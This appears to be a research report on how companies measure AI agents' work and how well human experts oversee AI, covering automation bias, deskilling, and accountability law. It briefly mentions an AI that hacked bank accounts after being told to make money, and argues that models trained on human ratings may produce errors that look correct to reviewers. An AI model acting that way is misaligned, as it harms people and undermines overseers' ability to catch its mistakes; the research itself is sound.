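### How AI companies count their agents' work

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to agents, but their published figures seem inconsistent. According to Infobae, Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a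 person to steer or contribute.

| Figure | What the company counted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, 26% | Research and development work that Claude led, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Google DeepMind, 91.3% | Code changes that AI made |
| Google DeepMind, 88.1% | Merge requests other than those that AI completed with fewer than three rounds of human instruction |

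Both Google DeepMind figures come from Huxiu, which also explains how the company calculated the second, 88.1%. The company counted a change as fully autonomous if a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, and only 11.9% of changes met that test. The remaining 88.1% would also include any changes that people wrote themselves.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, corrects it three times and approves the result. Anthropic's first measure would count this as code written by Claude. Google DeepMind's measures would count it as a change made by AI, but not as an autonomous one. Anthropic's second measure would depend on whether the rating model judged the work to be led by Claude or by the engineer, and it also covers research tasks that involve no code. Comparing 26% with 11.9% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are twice as independent. None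 of the four figures measures how carefully anyone checked the work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives a figure of 75% for Google as a whole and reports that human developers review this code, but not how thoroughly.

A high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean that a company gets much more done. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it believed the speed had not doubled.

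A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had similarly guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they submit, so the prediction would require standards to have dropped a long way. But the prediction can hold even if all the code is good. If an engineer spends 30% of her week writing code and an agent reduces that to nothing, she gets through only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as much work, because the other 70% takes as long as before.

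Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements can both be true if AI's contribution has only kept progress at its earlier pace, or if that contribution grew between the two statements.

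Outsiders cannot settle this while each company chooses its own measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common set of measures, including how researchers divide their time and whether oversight keeps pace with the work. Records of the hours staff spend writing, instructing agents and reviewing their work would show directly how close a company is to the limit of what its staff can review.

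### What does expert correction add?

Trials with programmers have mostly compared people who use AI with people who do not, and their results vary. He et al. cite randomised trials in which developers finished separate tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. They also cite a 2025 study by Becker et al. at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. The code may partly explain the difference, since the METR developers worked on mature projects and He et al. also found the smallest gains in old repositories. The METR result also dates from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

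These trials test only for augmentation. To measure what the expert adds to the agent, researchers have to score the agent's work before she corrects it and again afterwards. If a is the share of tasks the agent gets right alone, and c is the share of its failures that the expert both finds and repairs, their joint success rate is:

T = a + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the expert reviews every task and repairs half of the agent's failures (c = 0.5). She raises the success rate from 60% to 80% with a weaker agent, and from 95% to 97.5% with a stronger one. If each review takes an hour, she repairs one task for every 5 hours of reviewing with the weaker agent and one for every 40 hours with the stronger one.

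The formula also assumes that she never spoils correct work. If she wrongly changed 3% of the stronger agent's correct results, she would spoil 2.85 tasks in every 100 and repair 2.5, so the average success rate would be slightly higher without her.

Agents can also shift experts' work from producing to correcting in fields other than software. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) tested a system that drafts applications to begin trials of a new drug in people. The system cut drafting time by about 97%, leaving experts to check that the text was complete, correct the terminology and adjust the emphasis. If drafting and revision had each taken 100 hours, the cut in drafting time alone would reduce the total from 200 hours to 103. The result is strong evidence of faster drafting, but it does not show how many errors the experts removed.

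*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) gives an example of what experts may need to correct. The researchers chose the papers they wanted a review to cover and had a language model write it, but the model left out eleven of them. AI-written reviews of this kind can look competent on a first reading, and an omission leaves nothing odd in the text for a reader to notice. The researchers could detect this one because they had a list of papers to check the text against.

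## Why do experts miss the AI's mistakes?

Experts can miss an AI's mistakes because they have little reason to check, because nothing shows them which answers need checking, or because they trust the AI over their own judgement. They may also be out of practice, or have the same misleading information as the AI. But experts also reject good advice, so urging them to be more sceptical would prevent some mistakes and cause others.

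### Better AI gives people less reason to check

Checking takes effort, and the more reliable an AI is, the less often that effort changes anything. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this trade-off with a recruiter who has to decide whether to interview a candidate. She can accept the AI's recommendation or study the application herself, which takes effort C, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1 to her. If studying the application always reveals the right answer, the effort is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C.

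Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI is wrong about 25% of candidates and she can't tell which, she checks everyone and gets every decision right. If it is wrong about 15%, checking isn't worth the effort to her, so she accepts every recommendation and 85% of her decisions are right. The better AI has lowered accuracy from 100% to 85%. Her choice is sensible for her because she counts her effort as well as accuracy, but her employer wants accuracy. An AI that was never wrong would bring accuracy back to 100%, so in this model the harm comes from AI that is good enough for her to stop checking but still makes mistakes.

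To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with one of three versions of it, and told those with AI how accurate their version was. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table gives his estimates for the other 32 applications, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

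| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | – | 75% | 85% | Over 99% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, as the model predicts. But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with none, so the better AI did not make them less careful than they would have been alone. The 1-point gap in accuracy between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker AI scored higher only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline (p of about 0.05).

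The experiment also departs from the model's assumption that effort guarantees the right answer, since recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better AI would have beaten both groups if the employer had simply followed it. Its users were 11 percentage points less accurate than it was, so in every 100 applications they must have overturned 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Even recruiters who had read that their AI was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

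Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear if the experiment were repeated. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", so the wording could have mattered as much as the percentages. The finding about extra time is firmer and supports the idea that people adjust their effort to what they expect of the AI, but it doesn't justify buying a worse AI to keep staff alert.

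### No sign of where the AI fails

If a reviewer could recognise the answers likely to be wrong, she could save effort by checking only those. Suppose an AI gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong. If all 10 are about tax law, she can review the tax questions and accept the rest. If the 10 wrong answers look just like the other 90, she has to check all 100. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the formal argument that an AI can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively when people cannot infer how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

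The word "jagged" became popular through an experiment at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which Dell'Acqua and other researchers first reported in 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 758 consultants worked on realistic business tasks without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on prompting. About half of them developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers.

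The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They got a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders that contained details needed to interpret the spreadsheet. The researchers had tried several versions of the task until they found one where GPT-4, given the instructions and all the material, reached the wrong conclusion.

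| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Persuasiveness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and course | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants did not have to use GPT-4's answer, and most of those who worked without GPT-4 solved the problem. The group that had taken the course spent the least time and did worst, although the difference in accuracy between the two groups with GPT-4 could be due to chance. The course may have made consultants more confident in the tool without showing them where it would fail.

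Graders who did not know the right answer gave recommendations written with AI higher scores for coherence and persuasiveness, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who treats a well-argued memo as a sign of careful analysis would have been more likely to accept the wrong brand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI for research on AI safety, suggests this might happen because developers train models partly on human ratings, which reward output that looks correct. The paper also argues that AI's errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know what to look for. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the BCG result is consistent with it.

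The BCG experiment is largely out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because it used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. The researchers say that any given task may become possible for AI when a new model appears. They included only one task chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, so the experiment shows that accuracy can fall, but not how often it does. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a recent model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken experts on many well-specified tasks but is still less reliable over long ones and worse at judging its own certainty. Consultants today would probably have to look for mistakes in different places, and the mistakes may be rarer.

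People also seem to learn little from the kind of mistake an AI makes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people and an AI that drew diagrams, with errors inserted at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the AI less when they had seen more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This may be reasonable with a jagged AI. A person who fails at an easy task usually fails at harder ones too, but the same failure by a jagged AI is weaker evidence that it will fail at harder tasks.

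### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because software marked a harmless spot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a tumour she would have noticed on her own because the software didn't mark it.

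Omissions are harder to catch than wrong marks, which at least show the radiologist where to look again. If software raises no alarm on 990 scans and one of them shows a cancer, somebody might have to read all 990 to find it. The green tick in Penda's clinics could cause the same kind of error if a clinician took it as proof that she had thought of everything.

A trial in Pakistan tested for errors of commission by giving some doctors advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to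 see either correct suggestions or suggestions with serious errors.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Doctors in the group with errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The newsletter gives the reduction as 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment, since the averages differ by 11.6. Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were correct 18.3 percentage points less often in the group with errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases they affected, the 11.6-point gap across all six cases means a gap of about 23 points in those three.

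AI-Rx attributes the lower score to "AI exposure", but the trial compared doctors given wrong AI advice with doctors given correct AI advice, and no group worked without AI. If unaided doctors would have scored 80%, for example, correct advice raised scores by about 5 points and wrong advice lowered them by about 7. The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every doctor had taken it. It does show that the training did not fully protect them from wrong advice.

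Experience offers some protection against missing the AI's mistakes, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
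|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would not learn how much experience matters when the software is wrong. The figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. They also don't show why the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. Some may have looked less carefully, and others may have seen the right answer but doubted themselves.

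### Rejecting good advice

Experts also make the opposite error and reject correct advice, as the radiologists reading knee scans did. Records from courts and workplaces suggest that this happens outside experiments too.

In the United States, judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, and in some courts an algorithm recommends what to do. Evaluating the judges' overrides is difficult because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed statistical methods to deal with this gap and applied them to bail decisions in one US city. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so some judges knew something useful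 that the algorithm did not account for.

Hiring managers did no better on average. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier summary of the paper, the companies introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and employees hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, so it would count it as a mistake if a manager knowingly chose a brilliant applicant who was likely to leave soon. The companies may have valued such applicants, but high turnover is expensive in this kind of work.

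An expert may also follow or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with whether she believes it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation may get less of the blame. She might therefore accept a recommendation she doubts, so her agreement would be weak evidence of its quality.

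Experts do sometimes catch the AI's mistakes. Staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score calculated from records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when the system showed some staff wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They may have noticed that the score did not fit what they had heard from the caller or read in the file.

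This finding is consistent with those from bail and hiring, because people can be good at spotting mistakes and still override too often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and a worker overrides 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. She corrects 20 wrong scores but rejects 190 right ones, so about nine in ten of her overrides are mistakes, even though she is twice as likely to override a wrong score as a right one.

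*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how such decisions are made. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past. That might be a real weakness of the algorithm, but a caseworker could raise the same objection to almost any score she disliked. The transcripts show how caseworkers justified their decisions but do not show whether the children were safer as a result.

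### Does using AI wear away skill?

An expert must be able to do at least part of a task herself to catch an AI's mistakes in it, and she may get worse at the task if she rarely works without help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this decline in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. One aim of the examination is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can point them out on the screen during the examination.

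HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports on a study of examinations that doctors carried out without AI, before and after their hospitals introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before, and in 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

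However, other changes might explain the fall, such as a different mix of patients. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the two groups of patients could have differed in other ways. Working conditions may also have changed, and the study did not follow a comparable group of doctors who never got AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

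Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to software marking growths on the screen may search less actively when it is off. If so, a few weeks without AI might restore her old habits. A real loss of skill would last longer and could require retraining. A hospital would need to respond differently in each case, but it can't tell from the before-and-after comparison which one has occurred.

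The study also measured what doctors found with the software off. It did not count the adenomas that both the software and the doctors missed when it was on, so it does not directly show how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Doctors who search less actively would probably miss more of those adenomas too. But AI may find enough extra adenomas to make up for the ones doctors now overlook. One expert quoted by Britain's Science Media Centre said that some people would therefore not care, but that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale.

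People who start their careers with AI may never develop the skill needed to catch its mistakes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child-abuse hotline followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. The newer workers' decisions weren't necessarily worse, since the scores may often be right. But when the senior workers leave, the hotline could lose the people most likely to question a faulty score. The study recommends that agencies with high staff turnover find ways to preserve senior workers' knowledge.

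### The same information, the same mistakes

Even a careful, skilled expert will miss an AI's mistake if the same information misleads them both. Suppose that at each of two companies, a recruiter and an AI each judge 80 of 100 applicants correctly. At the first company, their mistakes are independent. At the second, both believe 10 applicants who exaggerated their qualifications, and each independently makes 10 more mistakes among the other 90.

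| Out of 100 applicants | Independent mistakes | Ten misleading applications |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 71 |
| Exactly one right | 32 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 11 |
| Most they could get right together | 96 | 89 |

The recruiter and the AI are equally accurate in both companies, but the second company's process is less reliable. It could look more reliable because the recruiter and the AI disagree less often there. When they agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time in the first company (4 of 68) and about 13% of the time in the second (11 of 82). Settling disputes more skilfully would not help with the second company's 10 exaggerated applications, because the recruiter and the AI never disagree about them.

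Telling the recruiter to read each application more carefully would not help much either. She would need a different source of information, such as a test, a reference or an interview. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had such a source in the patient's clinical history.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) shows that a second opinion may add little when the person giving it has no independent knowledge. It notes that in a 2022 experiment, people who consulted an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. The newer experiments used topics on which participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model did not, and tried several ways of helping them judge its answers. None of these gave an overall advantage. The lack of independent knowledge is only part of the explanation, because the model was already highly accurate, which also left less room for improvement.

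## Does a human decision-maker make the team accountable?

A team is accountable when a known person or body has to explain its decisions, answer questions about them and bear the consequences. Having a human make the final decision does not guarantee this, because an organisation can put someone's name on a decision letter even if that person cannot explain or change the decision. A team of experts and AI has to meet three tests: someone can explain the decision, the person affected can challenge it, and someone with real control over it bears the consequences if it was wrong.

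### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company gets 400 applications for a job. A vendor's model scores each one from 0 to 100. The hiring manager's policy is to interview only people who score 60 or more, and she gives a recruiter one eight-hour day to go through the list. One applicant scores 58. The recruiter sees the score, glances at his application and clicks "reject". He receives an email with her name at the bottom.

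| | Vendor | Recruiter | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | How the model scores | The click | The cut-off, the schedule and the choice of vendor |
| Can explain | What the model tends to reward | That 58 is below 60 | Why the cut-off is 60 |
| Can reverse the rejection | No | Not under the policy | Yes |
| Known to the applicant | No | Yes | No |

A proper explanation needs all three of them, and the applicant has heard from only one. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from computing, management, social science and law, and argues that AI can hide inequality in hiring because it makes decisions harder to trace and many people already regard it as legitimate. If the applicant insists on a reason, the recruiter may reread the application and find one, such as a gap between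 jobs. This would sound like an explanation even if the gap had no effect on his score.

He can't do much to challenge the decision either. The recruiter might agree on a second reading that he deserves an interview, but the policy doesn't let her offer one. His complaint has to reach the manager, and he doesn't know there was a cut-off to complain about.

Suppose the model turns out to mark down anyone who has changed careers. The company may well discipline the recruiter for not noticing. But she had 72 seconds for each application, and spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 33 hours. The vendor and the manager had far more control over the result than she did.

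### Why have a named person at all?

A person has to answer for a decision because software cannot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system is not a legal person under American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. It can't be a defendant or pay a victim. A human can also listen to information the model wasn't built to use, such as an applicant's reasons for changing careers. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner, "not a committee", who answers for its performance and failures.

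Some of these arguments support holding the company or the manager accountable rather than the recruiter. A company is a legal person too, so a court can order it to compensate the applicant without finding any employee at fault. RAND's "owner" is accountable for a whole system, and that description fits the manager better than a recruiter who clicks through the system's results.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid this rule by adding a human step. It ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. By that reasoning,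 the applicant's score of 58 may itself have been an automated decision, despite the recruiter's click.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act goes further by setting out what human oversight must involve. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and divides the duties between the "provider", here the vendor, and the "deployer", here the employer.

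Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The design must help them stay aware of their own automation bias.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using such a system. Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

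The company in the example would struggle to comply with Article 26, because its recruiter has no authority to interview someone who scored 58. It is less clear whether 72 seconds per application counts as adequate support, since the Act sets no minimum time. An employer can also assign a trained overseer without finding out whether she catches errors. But the fines for breaking these rules, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, fall on the vendor or the employer, not the recruiter. That brings the consequences closer to the people with control, although the company can still discipline the recruiter.

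None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, a law firm). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products (Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation). An applicant rejected today can rely on the GDPR but not on Articles 14 and 26.

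Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 law in the US state of Colorado. It covers discrimination suits over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced, and divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Under this law, the vendor in the example could no longer escape fault just by blaming the employer.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that naming a human decision-maker can make accountability worse. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

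One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water supply to part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply didn't work because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

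In a front-page headline less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew scrutiny away from the designers of the control room, the managers who had known about the blockages for weeks, and a regulator that paid too little attention to valves.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software failed to identify the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and didn't brake. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a car nearly always drives itself. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. RAND reports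 that the case ended five years after the crash, when the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. An operator can therefore be a moral crumple zone even when she is partly at fault, if she takes most of the blame for a failure to which several people contributed.

Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. It is also sometimes fair to hold the nearest human responsible. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that airline pilots are legally responsible for the aircraft even while software flies it, and treats them as another crumple zone. But pilots have years of training and the authority to take over, so they have more of the control that their responsibility implies than the recruiter, who lacks both the time and the authority.

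### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan objects to an earlier step, the decision to adopt the system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't supervise the algorithms as the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, because officials can reassure the public that a human has the last word. If the system then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

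In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. Officers were supposed to treat such a match only as a lead and investigate further. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. He may have been right about the detectives, but his explanation placed no blame on the software or the decision to buy it.

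Working conditions make supervision harder still. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Even so, keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

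One objection is that "can't" is too strong, because staff at the child-abuse hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Green could answer that people also reject many correct recommendations, as most of the judges in the bail study did, so catching a few errors doesn't prove that oversight improves decisions overall. Another objection is that without human review, the rejected applicant would have nobody to ask. That is a good reason to keep someone who can hear his complaint, but it doesn't show that the reviewer can spot errors in the other 399 applications.

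Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This moves the burden from the individual overseer to the institution that chooses the system.

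A company could do the testing without any new law. It could slip 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores into a recruiter's list and count how many she corrects. If she corrects 5, the company should not tell applicants that a human checks the scores. The test results would go out of date whenever the vendor changed the model. Public approval is harder to transfer to a company, since an employer has no voters and its future applicants can't easily organise.

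### Does being held accountable make people check?

A named decision-maker may improve decisions as well as answer for them, because some experiments suggest that accountability makes people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students work with an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In a later study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

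The effect was less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect, perhaps because airline pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can't add much. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more. Feeling accountable may make pilots check, or careful pilots may simply both feel more accountable and check more.

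*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on hiring, which is closer to the example. Participants chose among job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read that they were responsible for the decision, others read that the system could make errors, and a comparison group got only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, although the researchers had expected it to. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

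The contrast makes sense if people need to know that there is something to look for. How researchers create accountability also matters. Kupfer and colleagues only had people read a sentence about responsibility, which is different from expecting someone to ask questions afterwards. An employer who adds "you are responsible for the final decision" to a recruiter's screen is doing much the same, so the study's result should worry anyone who relies on such notices.

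Putting money at stake may work better than a reminder. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) varied how much people stood to lose when they used AI advice to detect fake reviews. Participants were better at discounting wrong advice when more was at stake. But higher stakes don't give people more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

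Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In the same study, participants who learned what automation bias is did better than those who were only prompted to verify the system's output.

Accountability can also push people towards whatever is easiest to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite research showing that people sometimes make worse decisions when they anticipate what a third party wants. A recruiter who must justify her decisions to the manager who bought the software may follow a score she doubts because nobody will criticise her for it, and so serve the applicant less well. Albright suggested something similar about judges and bail recommendations.

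### How do people divide the blame?

When an AI helps cause harm, many people blame the AI, even though it can't pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases, including a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

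Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the company, but some often went to the user or the victim, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". This leakage occurred in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to tell us much about the typical amount, but even a small shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror moves 10 percentage points of fault to a victim who has lost $100,000. If the law only reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, she gets $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a stricter rule that denies compensation to a victim who is even partly at fault, she gets nothing.

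Participants rarely moved a party across such a threshold after learning about its financial effect. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow change to the law for cases where someone deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect full compensation from any defendant who was partly at fault, so the way jurors divided the blame between defendants would matter less.

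Who gets blamed also depends on what the human did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. The user had given an innocent instruction and approved nothing. Participants judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged several scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, and some also blamed the human in each one. People who knew more about AI often attributed the behaviour to poor prompting. An expert who approves an AI's work might therefore get more blame than the user in the hacking story, especially from colleagues who know the tools, but neither study tested that.

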